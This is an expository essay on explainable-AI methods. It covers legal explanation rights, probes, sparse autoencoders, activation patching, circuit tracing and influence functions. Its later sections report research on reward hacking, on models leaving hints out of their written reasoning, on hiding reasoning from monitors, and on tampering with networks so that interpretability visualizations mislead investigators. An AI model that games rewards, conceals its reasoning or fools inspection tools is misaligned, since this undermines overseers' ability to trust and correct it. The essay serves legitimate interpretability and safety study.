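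They also reviewed more than 50 surveys and found that many of their taxonomies served mainly to organize chapters. This probably explains some of the trouble with inspection, because each method has to go in one chapter even when it does two things.

**Sorting by the question asked** suits people who need an explanation better than people who write surveys. Paterakis and colleagues go furthest in this direction. They compiled 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and divided the subject into six parts: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and how the results reach the user. They place most existing explanation research under just one of these, the model's output, so the distinction between inspection and outcome explanation becomes a detail within that part.

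One question can have several correct answers, however. Shapley values give at least three correct answers to "Why did Ana get 0.8?", depending on whom we compare her with, and a counterfactual would be a fourth. An analyst who starts from the question still has to decide what kind of result would answer it and how to check that result.

The distinction behind inspection therefore seems worth keeping, but separate from the distinction between global and local explanations. It separates results that readers can use to predict what the model will do from those they can't. The survey mistakenly applied this distinction only to whole models. It treated every explanation of a single output as if it came with a predictor, and many don't.

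### A refused phone contract

A case that the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided in February 2025 (C-203/22) provides a practical test. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked for the information about the logic of such decisions to which the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people.

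The Court held that the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

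The Court's own example is to say how the result would change if the data changed. This is a sensitivity analysis around one person, which belongs in the unnamed cell of the earlier table. Other phrases in the ruling sound closer to the problems the survey names: "procedure and principles" sounds like a request to explain the whole model, and "actually applied" to one person's data sounds like outcome explanation.

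Suppose that Ben makes the same demand. These are some of the answers that the lender could give:

| Answer | Problem | Use to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The full table of four scores | Disclosure of the model | Clear here, but unreadable with thirty features |
| "We generally approve people with high incomes" | Model explanation, with 75% fidelity | Correct about his refusal, but hides that repaying his loan would be enough |
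| A partial dependence plot for existing loans | Inspection | Misleading, because the plot is flat |
| "Your score of 0.2 would be 0.8 with a high income, or 0.5 without your loan, and we approve from 0.5" | Sensitivity of one output | Tells him two ways to get approval |

The last answer is the closest to the Court's example. It needs no surrogate, and an authority with access to the model can check it with two queries. This makes it more useful to people who want to contest a decision than an answer that depends on how well a surrogate fits.

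The Court said only that counterfactual information might be enough, so it may not be sufficient in every case. The word "actually" also raises a difficulty for surrogates. A rule that imitates a model's decisions is not the procedure the lender applied. If the two rely on different features, the rule would misinform the customer even when it gives the right decision.

A court or authority that weighs trade secrets against the customer's rights may need more explanation than the customer. It could ask for a surrogate of the whole model and the surrogate's fidelity, or for each feature's effect across all applicants, to judge whether the lender's answer is representative. One dispute can therefore require several kinds of explanation for different readers.

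### Classifying a request or a method

The following steps settle most cases:

1. **Look for an existing model.** If the task is to learn an understandable model from data, it is transparent design, and accuracy is the measure of success.
2. **State what the answer should be about.** This may be one output, the outputs for a certain population, or an internal part of the model. For outputs, say whether the score or the decision matters.
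3. **Decide whether the reader needs to predict other outputs.** If so, the task calls for a surrogate. It is model explanation if the surrogate must work for all inputs, and outcome explanation if it only has to work near one. Measure fidelity on fresh cases from the same range.
4. **Otherwise, treat it as inspection.** Name the property precisely enough that an experiment on the model could show the answer to be wrong, and run that experiment.
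5. **Classify a method by what it returns,** whatever its inventors call it. If it returns two things, classify each of them. LORE, for example, returns a rule from a local surrogate together with counterfactual rules, and a reader can check each counterfactual with a query.

Here is how the steps apply to some of the cases above:

| Request or method | Result | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
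| "Which short set of rules reproduces your decisions?" | Model explanation | Compare its fidelity with that of always approving |
| "Does a higher income ever lower the score?" | Inspection over all inputs | Search for an applicant for whom it does |
| "What would have changed your decision about me?" | Inspection of one output | Change the data and query the model |
| TreeView | Model explanation | Measure the tree's fidelity |
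| FIRM | Inspection over all inputs | Look for interactions that the averages hide |
| Integrated gradients | Inspection of one output | Add up the attributions and try other baselines |
| Reconstructing images from a network's encoding | Inspection of an internal part | Compare the reconstruction with the original |

Some requests are too vague to classify. If a customer asks a lender to "explain the algorithm", no one can answer step 3 without knowing what the customer wants to do. A customer who wants to know whether to apply again after a pay rise needs only one query about their own case. A debt adviser who wants to tell hundreds of clients in advance whether the lender will accept them needs a surrogate that works for all of them.

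## Inspecting the inside of a deep network

Sensitivity analysis and partial dependence only require an analyst to change a model's inputs and record its outputs. Someone who has a neural network's weights can also examine the numbers it computes in between. Guidotti and colleagues count this as model inspection too, and 11 of the 20 methods in their inspection table are for deep networks. They classify seven of those as activation maximization, the search for an input that strongly activates a chosen component of the network.

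The seven methods differ more than this label suggests. Yosinski and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues generate such inputs, but Zeiler and Fergus trace an activation back to the patches of a real image that caused it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby study how a network's layers compress information during training and do not search for an input.

Researchers now call the study of a network's internal computations mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. The paper distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that change something inside it. Observation can show what information a network contains, but an investigator usually has to intervene to find out whether the network uses it.

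### A loan network with three neurons

An invented network shows the difference. It produces the loan model's four scores using three neurons. With $i = 1$ for a high income and $l = 1$ for an existing loan (and 0 otherwise), it computes

$$A = \max(0,\, l - i), \qquad B = \max(0,\, i + l - 1), \qquad C = i, \qquad \text{score} = 0.5 - 0.3A + 0.3B.$$

The number that a neuron produces for a given input is its activation:

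| Applicant | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no loan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, loan (Ben) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| High income, no loan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| High income, loan (Ana) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Neuron A responds to applicants with a loan and a low income, and neuron B to applicants with a loan and a high income. Neuron C copies the applicant's income, but the score doesn't depend on it.

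### What excites a component

For a network that classifies images, activation maximization usually takes five steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and record the activation of the chosen component.
3. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect that activation.
4. Adjust all the pixels slightly to raise it.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

The result approximates

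$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the component's activation for the input $x$. The regularizer $R(x)$ penalizes unnatural inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Without a regularizer, the search can end up far from any real input. In the loan network, it would maximize A by lowering the applicant's income and then adding loans indefinitely, since an applicant with 100 loans gives A an activation of 100. With images, a search can produce an image that looks like static to a person but that the network labels with high confidence.

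Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by searching only among images that a second network can generate, which look almost real. But the second network has learned what real images look like, so a convincing beak in the result may come more from that network than from the component under study.

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people. They showed participants either synthetic images or natural photographs that strongly activated a component, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants did better after seeing natural photographs. The task may favour photographs, since the new images were photographs too, but these networks also process photographs in practice. Investigators can easily find strongly activating photographs by running the network on a large collection and keeping those with the highest activations.

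Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls a network can make the synthetic pictures from activation maximization show anything. They started with a unit that responds to feathers and added a detector that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images used in the search. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to donuts in artificial images, so activation maximization produces a picture of a donut.

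Altering the whole final layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier uses the same trick. A second attack, on a different network, made all 512 units in one layer produce almost the same picture without changing accuracy.

Their test of an ordinary, unaltered network is more worrying for researchers who study their own models. For each class, such as cats, the test compared the activations from photographs with those from the synthetic picture in every layer. In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic cat's activations differed from a cat photograph's about as much as an airplane photograph's did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Both kinds of image excite the final cat unit, but they seem to do so by different routes through the network. The test covered only the final units of a single network,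 so synthetic pictures for other components may match photographs more closely.

Even in principle, knowing which input maximizes a function reveals little about the function's other values. Ben's application maximizes A, but it would also maximize a neuron whose activation was 1 for him and 0.9 for everybody else. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a component's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them cannot guarantee a better prediction for a new input than guessing halfway between the two activations. They recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses with other methods.

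### What a probe can read

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. The investigator records the activations for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A common choice is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, describe how researchers used probes in the late 2010s to catalogue what language networks represent, such as grammatical categories and the length of a sentence.

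A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and that direction can combine many neurons. In the loan network, the activations of neurons A and B add up to 1 for applicants with a loan and 0 for the others. A probe can therefore detect loan status from the two neurons together, although neither shows it alone.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews, without labels marking the reviews as positive or negative. They found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of the text. On its own, this neuron classified reviews about as well as strong existing methods. When they fixed its value by hand, the network generated positive or negative reviews accordingly, so the neuron also influenced the network's output.

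A probe's accuracy alone would not have established that influence. In the loan network, a probe can predict an applicant's income perfectly from C, but changing C has no effect on the score because the network uses income only through A and B.

A complicated probe can also compute things that the network does not. With enough layers, it might calculate a property that the activations contain only very indirectly, or memorize its training examples. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and compare their accuracy with that of the same kind of probe trained on arbitrary labels. If the two are close, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

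### Splitting activations with sparse autoencoders

An investigator has to know what to look for before training a probe. Examining neurons one by one avoids this, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so each property corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. Researchers call these properties features, but "internal features" is clearer here because a model's inputs, such as income, are also called features.

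A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations $h$ into a list $z$ of strengths, one for each internal feature. Its second half multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results to get the copy $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

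$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes using many internal features at once. To interpret an internal feature, researchers look for a common theme in the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The penalty in the second term makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of internal features and miss weak ones. Suppose an internal feature has a true strength of 1. The autoencoder sets $z$ to minimize $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimated strength is 0.9, and the autoencoder would miss an internal feature with a true strength below 0.1. Some newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest internal features for each input.

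Another side effect, called absorption, is harder to avoid. Barez and colleagues give the example of an internal feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" includes part of its direction. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single merged direction, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, reproduces the activation equally well with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Keeping only the $k$ strongest internal features still favors merging, because merging two of them leaves room for another.

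Absorption makes an internal feature unreliable as a detector. Someone who relied on the feature for words that start with S would miss "short", which a probe for the first letter might detect.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting point. When researchers trained autoencoders on the same data from different starting points, often fewer than half of the features were the same. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, but rare ones vary a lot. An investigator who finds a rare feature, such as one for deception, should therefore check whether a second autoencoder finds it too.

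Barez and colleagues cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark in which improving an autoencoder's balance between accurate copying and sparsity did not reliably improve its results on practical tasks. They recommend comparing autoencoders with simpler methods in safety-critical work, and suggest that probes may be more reliable when the investigator already knows which concept to look for. Because investigators can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, exploration remains the strongest reason to use an autoencoder.

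### Replacing an internal value

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a component by replacing its activation during a run:

1. Choose two inputs that lead to different outputs.
2. Run the network on one of them and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other, but replace one component's activation with the saved value.
4. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and see how far the output moves.

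In the invented loan network, we can run Ben's application with activations from Ana's. Their scores differ by 0.6.

| Activations taken from Ana | A | B | C | Ben's score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0% |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |

Patching shows at once that C is irrelevant to the score, although a probe can read income from it.

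The result also depends on whether we record the score or the decision. The lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, so replacing either A or B in Ben's run with Ana's activation is enough to reverse his refusal. If we instead put one of Ben's activations into Ana's run, her score falls to 0.5 and the lender still approves her. Someone who recorded only decisions would conclude from Ben's run that each neuron is decisive, and from Ana's that neither matters.

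The patches to Ben's run show that Ana's value for either A or B is sufficient for approval, and the patches to Ana's run show that neither value is necessary. Large networks often have several components that can do the same job, so removing one may change nothing even if the network normally relies on it.

Investigators can also replace an activation with a fixed value, but the result depends on which value they choose. In Ana's run, her score is 0.5 if we set B to zero and 0.575 if we set it to 0.25, its average over the four kinds of applicant. Choosing a baseline for an attribution presents the same difficulty.

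Patching can also create internal states that never occur in a normal run. When we put Ana's value of B into Ben's run, A and B are both 1, which no applicant in the table can produce. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness when they average over unrealistic cases. In a large network, later layers might respond to such a state differently than to any real input, so an effect is more convincing if it appears with many pairs of inputs.

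### Tracing circuits

A list of important components doesn't show how they combine into a circuit, such as the quotation-mark circuit in the sparse language model described earlier. In the loan network, one circuit runs from the two inputs through A to the score. For Ben, it contributes −0.3 to the score, which is A's activation of 1 multiplied by its weight of −0.3.

Circuit tracing looks for such paths between internal features. Barez and colleagues describe a version for language models that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

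1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of each layer's main block of neurons, using internal features from that layer and earlier ones.
2. Put these predictions in place of the blocks to get a replacement model.
3. Run the original model on one prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. Copy the factors it uses to rescale activations as well.
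4. Add a correction in each layer for the transcoder's errors, so that the replacement model exactly matches the original on this prompt.
5. Calculate how much each internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output, and draw the contributions as a graph.

Copying the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the last step possible. With these fixed, each internal feature's activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, cut off at a threshold.

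The replacement model is a surrogate, so its fidelity matters. The exact match in step 4 doesn't measure fidelity, because the corrections would produce a match however bad the transcoder was. In a test without the corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next piece of text as the original on only about half of the prompts. This is still far better than always predicting the most common piece, since a language model chooses among many thousands. But a graph can leave out a large part of the computation, so readers need to know how big the corrections were.

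The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed. If a model makes a mistake because it used the wrong name from earlier in the text, the graph can show how that name led to the answer, but not why the model used it. Barez and colleagues add that fidelity is higher when models recall facts than when they do arithmetic or complex reasoning. The graph is best treated as a hypothesis, which investigators can test by changing an internal feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

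### Unspoken words in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study that combined reading and replacing activations in several versions of its language model Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the final layer's activations, at the same position $t$ in the text and at later positions $t'$. They then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

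$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's last step, which scores every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

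When researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

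Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to examine probes. They built a probe for each unspoken step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split the probe's direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the lens part at its original value. Most of what these probes detected therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

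The lens can also show information that the model isn't using for the task. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers replaced it with "French", Claude named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages. A safety auditor who found "deceive" in the lens would therefore still have to test whether it affected the model's behaviour.

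Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions, such as replacing France with China when asking about its capital, language and continent. This gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may not capture how the model represents them. The standard lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it shows little that people can interpret in the first third of the layers.

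Anthropic developed both the lens and the models, so outside checks matter. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Neither source independently repeats the main experiments on Claude.

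It is also unclear how much such tools add to observing a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents tools for reading another model's activations and asked them to predict how it would behave in different circumstances. The agents did no better than agents given only transcripts of what the model had written.

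## What the four problems leave out for deep networks

Circuits, probe directions and patched activations all fit the definition of model inspection, which covers "some property of $b$" without limiting what the property may be. A researcher who claims that a language model closes quotation marks with a particular set of 12 parts is therefore solving an inspection problem, but the definition provides no way to tell whether the claim is true.

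The definitions also leave out questions about which training examples led to a deep network's answer, how an ability developed during training, and whether the network's own explanation of its answer is true. All four problems treat a predictor as something that returns a single label, and the three black-box problems start from a model that is already trained.

### Testing a claim about a mechanism

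A circuit diagram produces no outputs to compare with the network's, so it has no fidelity to measure, but it does imply how changing the network should affect its output. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues developed a systematic test of such implications. They patch activations from one run of the network into another and count how often the output matches the prediction.

Take the loan network with three neurons. A probe can read income perfectly from neuron C, so somebody might claim that C supplies the income figure on which the score depends. If so, copying C's activation from one applicant's run into another's should give the second applicant the score for the first one's income. Each of the four kinds of applicant can be the donor or the recipient, which allows 16 swaps:

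| Claim | Swaps that match the prediction | Swaps predicted to change the score | Matches among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| C supplies the income figure for the score | 12 of 16 | 4 | 0 |
| B adds 0.3 for a high income with a loan | 16 of 16 | 6 | 6 |

The false claim about C passes 75% of the tests because most of the swaps shouldn't change the score anyway. A surrogate that always approves has 75% fidelity to the loan model for much the same reason. Only the swaps where a claim predicts a change are informative, and the claim about C fails all four of those.

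A hypothesis can also predict a network's internal values instead of its outputs. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network that works out each bracket separately should hold the value −1 after reading the 3. One that keeps a running total, flipping signs where needed, should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The values that probes read from the networks fitted the running total better. This test can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same final answer, but somebody has to think of both first.

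Zednik also objects that a probe's reading gives engineers no obvious way to change what the network does. He prefers a study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate pictures of churches. They found units that corresponded to trees and switched them off, and the networks then generated churches without trees, with no loss of picture quality. They also removed unwanted textures by switching off the units responsible.

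Another way to test an explanation method is to plant a fault in a network and see whether the method finds it. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of networks trained on photographs with the name of the class printed on top. The printed name was more reliable in some training sets than in others, so some networks came to depend on it and others did not. Tests on specially made images showed which networks did. A method that measures how much a concept matters should then give the printed text a high score for the networks that depend on it and a low score for the rest. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

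None of these tests shows that an explanation is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks exhaustively and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests. Researchers also lack an agreed standard for judging claims about mechanisms. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions, whereas a surrogate can be judged on little more than its fidelity and size.

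### Long outputs and many steps

The formula for fidelity counts the cases in which $c(x) = b(x)$. It can be applied to answers that are whole texts, but exact agreement is then a useless standard. If a surrogate predicts each token of a language model's text correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a probability of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of reproducing a 500-token answer. Even the model itself might not reproduce its own answer on a second run, since text generation usually involves some randomness.

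An analyst can turn the task back into classification by asking about one property of the text, such as whether a letter from the lender refuses the loan. Every method in the earlier sections then applies. But the analyst has to know which property matters, and the explanation covers only that property.

Models that act over many steps are harder to fit into the four problems, because each action changes the model's next input. Suppose the lender uses a language model that handles an application in ten steps, and it opens the wrong customer's file at step 2. If it then refuses the applicant because of a loan listed in that file, an outcome explanation of the last step would correctly name the loan as the reason, even though the loan belongs to someone else.

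One can find the decisive step by restarting the run from different points. If 95 of 100 runs restarted just before step 2 end in approval, but only 4 of 100 restarted just after it do, then step 2 explains the refusal. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence and measured how much the sentence changed the distribution of final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most. A solution of 150 sentences requires 15,000 continuations, and the result applies only to that solution.

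### Patterns that nobody can name

The definitions require explanations that people can interpret. This is easy for models that assess loans, because their features already have names. A deep network, however, may rely on patterns that have no name and that people cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each photograph very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked ordinary but mostly had the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% for a network trained normally and 10% for random guessing. The new network could only have learned to classify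 normal photographs from the tiny alterations, so those must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats and dogs.

A heatmap for a deep network might correctly highlight the important pixels and still mean nothing to its reader. Zednik points out that a heatmap explains a decision only if the highlighted parts look like something recognizable. He suggests that researchers may sometimes have to replace recognizable concepts with mathematical descriptions that predict a network's behaviour, as in parts of cognitive science. Courts could rely on expert witnesses to interpret these descriptions.

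This seems reasonable for engineers, who mainly need to predict and control a system. It is much less satisfactory for a refused applicant, who would have to trust an expert instead of the model. It also stretches the survey's definitions, because a description that only specialists can follow is interpretable only to some readers.

### Which training examples mattered

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes three things that can be transparent: the whole model, its individual parts and the algorithm that trained it. None of the survey's three black-box problems concerns the training algorithm.

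Influence functions are the classic way to connect a prediction to the training data. They estimate how a model would change if one example had been missing, without training it again. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained model's parameters and $L(z, \hat\theta)$ for its error on the example $z$, removing $z$ from $n$ examples changes the parameters by approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

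where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters and $H$ measures how sharply the average error curves around $\hat\theta$.

Suppose Ben's score of 0.2 is the share of similar past borrowers who repaid, and the lender has records of ten such borrowers, two of whom repaid. The share is the single parameter $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. For a borrower who repaid, the gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing one such borrower's record would lower Ben's score by 0.08. The exact fall is 0.089, from 2/10 to 1/9.

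If the lender had 100 records, 20 of them repaid, Ben's score would still be 0.2, but removing one repaid record would lower it by only 0.008. Two identical models can therefore depend on the training data in different ways, and no amount of querying would reveal which is which, because influence is not a property of $b$. The survey allows the set $X$ to be the original training inputs, but calculating influence also requires the correct answers and the training procedure.

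Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning and showed how much a single example can matter. They used a classifier trained on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish, and 591 test images that it labelled correctly. For 57% of the test images, they could reverse the prediction by imperceptibly altering one training image and retraining the classifier's final layer. By altering ten training images for each test image, they could reverse all but one of the predictions.

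The estimates are less reliable for whole deep networks, because these have too many parameters to calculate $H$ exactly and their training usually stops before the error reaches a minimum. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scaled an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that a training text's influence often dropped to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt.

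OLMoTrace (2025) searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows where the words occur, but the model might have written the same answer without that passage. MAGIC (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates how each training example's influence passes through every step of training. It predicts the effect of removing examples almost perfectly in tests where earlier methods' estimates correlated only weakly with the true effect. But it has to go back through the training run for each output it explains, and its answer applies only to that run. By 2026, work on tracing outputs to training data had grown enough for Barez and colleagues to give it its own chapter.

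### How the model got there

The survey includes one method that studies training itself, the information plane of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. At each stage of training, they estimated how much information each layer held about the input and how much about the correct answer, and plotted the two against each other. In their networks, the layers first gained information about both and later lost information about the input. They proposed that this second phase, which they called compression, is why deep networks do well on new cases.

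Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found that compression depended mainly on the network's activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its activation. Compression appeared with the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, but generally not with the more common ReLU, which has no upper limit. Networks without compression could still do well on new cases.

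A single neuron shows how the activation function can produce the effect. Suppose four equally common inputs give it totals of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and we measure information by sorting its activations into bins of width 0.5. With tanh, the activations are about −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91, which fall into four different bins and so carry 2 bits of information. If training then makes the weights five times larger, all four activations move close to −1 or 1. They now occupy two bins and appear to carry only 1 bit. With ReLU, the measured information is 1.5 bits both before and after the weights grow. The tanh neuron still has four distinct activations, so the apparent loss comes from the binning.

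Training is still worth studying despite the dispute. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network learned from 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the rest for thousands more rounds of training before improving rapidly. The researchers had worked out the method the finished network used, so they could look for traces of it in earlier versions. The method had begun to form after about 1,400 rounds, while the network still gave most of its answers from memory, and the sudden improvement came at around 10,000.

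One could inspect every saved version of the network as a separate black box. Someone who tested only the outputs of the version saved after 5,000 rounds would probably have concluded that it could only memorize. The survey's definitions cover each version, but not how one turned into the next.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

People can now ask a language model why it gave an answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, rather than a surrogate fitted to the model or a measurement of it. The nearest category is transparent design, but writing explanations does not make a network's internal workings easier to understand.

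Gilpin and colleagues saw the main difficulty in 2018, which was that a reasonable explanation could accompany a decision made on unreasonable grounds. Some image classifiers already produced a sentence to justify each label. This difficulty arose because developers had trained them on explanations written by people, and at least one system produced its explanation after the decision. If an explanation was unreasonable, either it or the decision could be wrong.

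Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested reasoning models in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and correct for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

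Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for hints that raised ethical problems, such as answers the model had supposedly obtained without permission. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

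These hints were easy to use, and a model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down. The research organization METR later tested hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and reported in August 2025 that models nearly always did so openly. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models could hide such reasoning from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions written by people. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared many recent models and described most of them as fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor through their written reasoning.

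The results are consistent with each other if written reasoning is a good record of the steps a model cannot do without writing, and a poor record of everything else. It would probably not reveal a bias against some loan applicants, because a model can apply such a bias without writing out any steps. If the written reasoning states that an applicant's gender was ignored, a lender should not rely on that statement, and could check it by changing the gender and running the application again.

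### Taxonomies made for deep networks

In the same year as the survey, Gilpin and colleagues divided explanations of deep networks into three groups. Explanations of processing concern why an input leads to an output, much like a trace of a running program. Explanations of representation concern what information a network contains, like a description of the program's data structures. Explanation-producing systems are networks designed either to be easier to explain or to generate their own explanations.

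They praised the survey's four groups as a guide to the range of methods, but wanted to show how to evaluate each kind. They therefore attached tests to their own groups:

| Group | Examples | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Surrogates, heatmaps | Agreement with the model, or with a direct measurement of its sensitivity |
| Representation | Roles of layers, neurons and directions | Performance on a related task; finding planted biases |
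| Explanation-producing | Attention, generated sentences | Human judgement; finding biases |

The division used by Gilpin and colleagues partly repairs the survey's main weakness. They also noticed that far fewer papers dealt with representation, which they attributed to the difficulty of evaluating such work. Their division works less well for circuits, which describe how a network processes one representation into another and so belong to both the processing and representation groups.

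Zednik starts from the questions people ask and sorts them using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The first level covers what a system does and why, the second covers how it does it, and the third covers where in the hardware this happens. For a loan model, a bank clerk needs to know what to enter and what comes out. An applicant or an auditor asks why, and an engineer who has to repair the system asks how.

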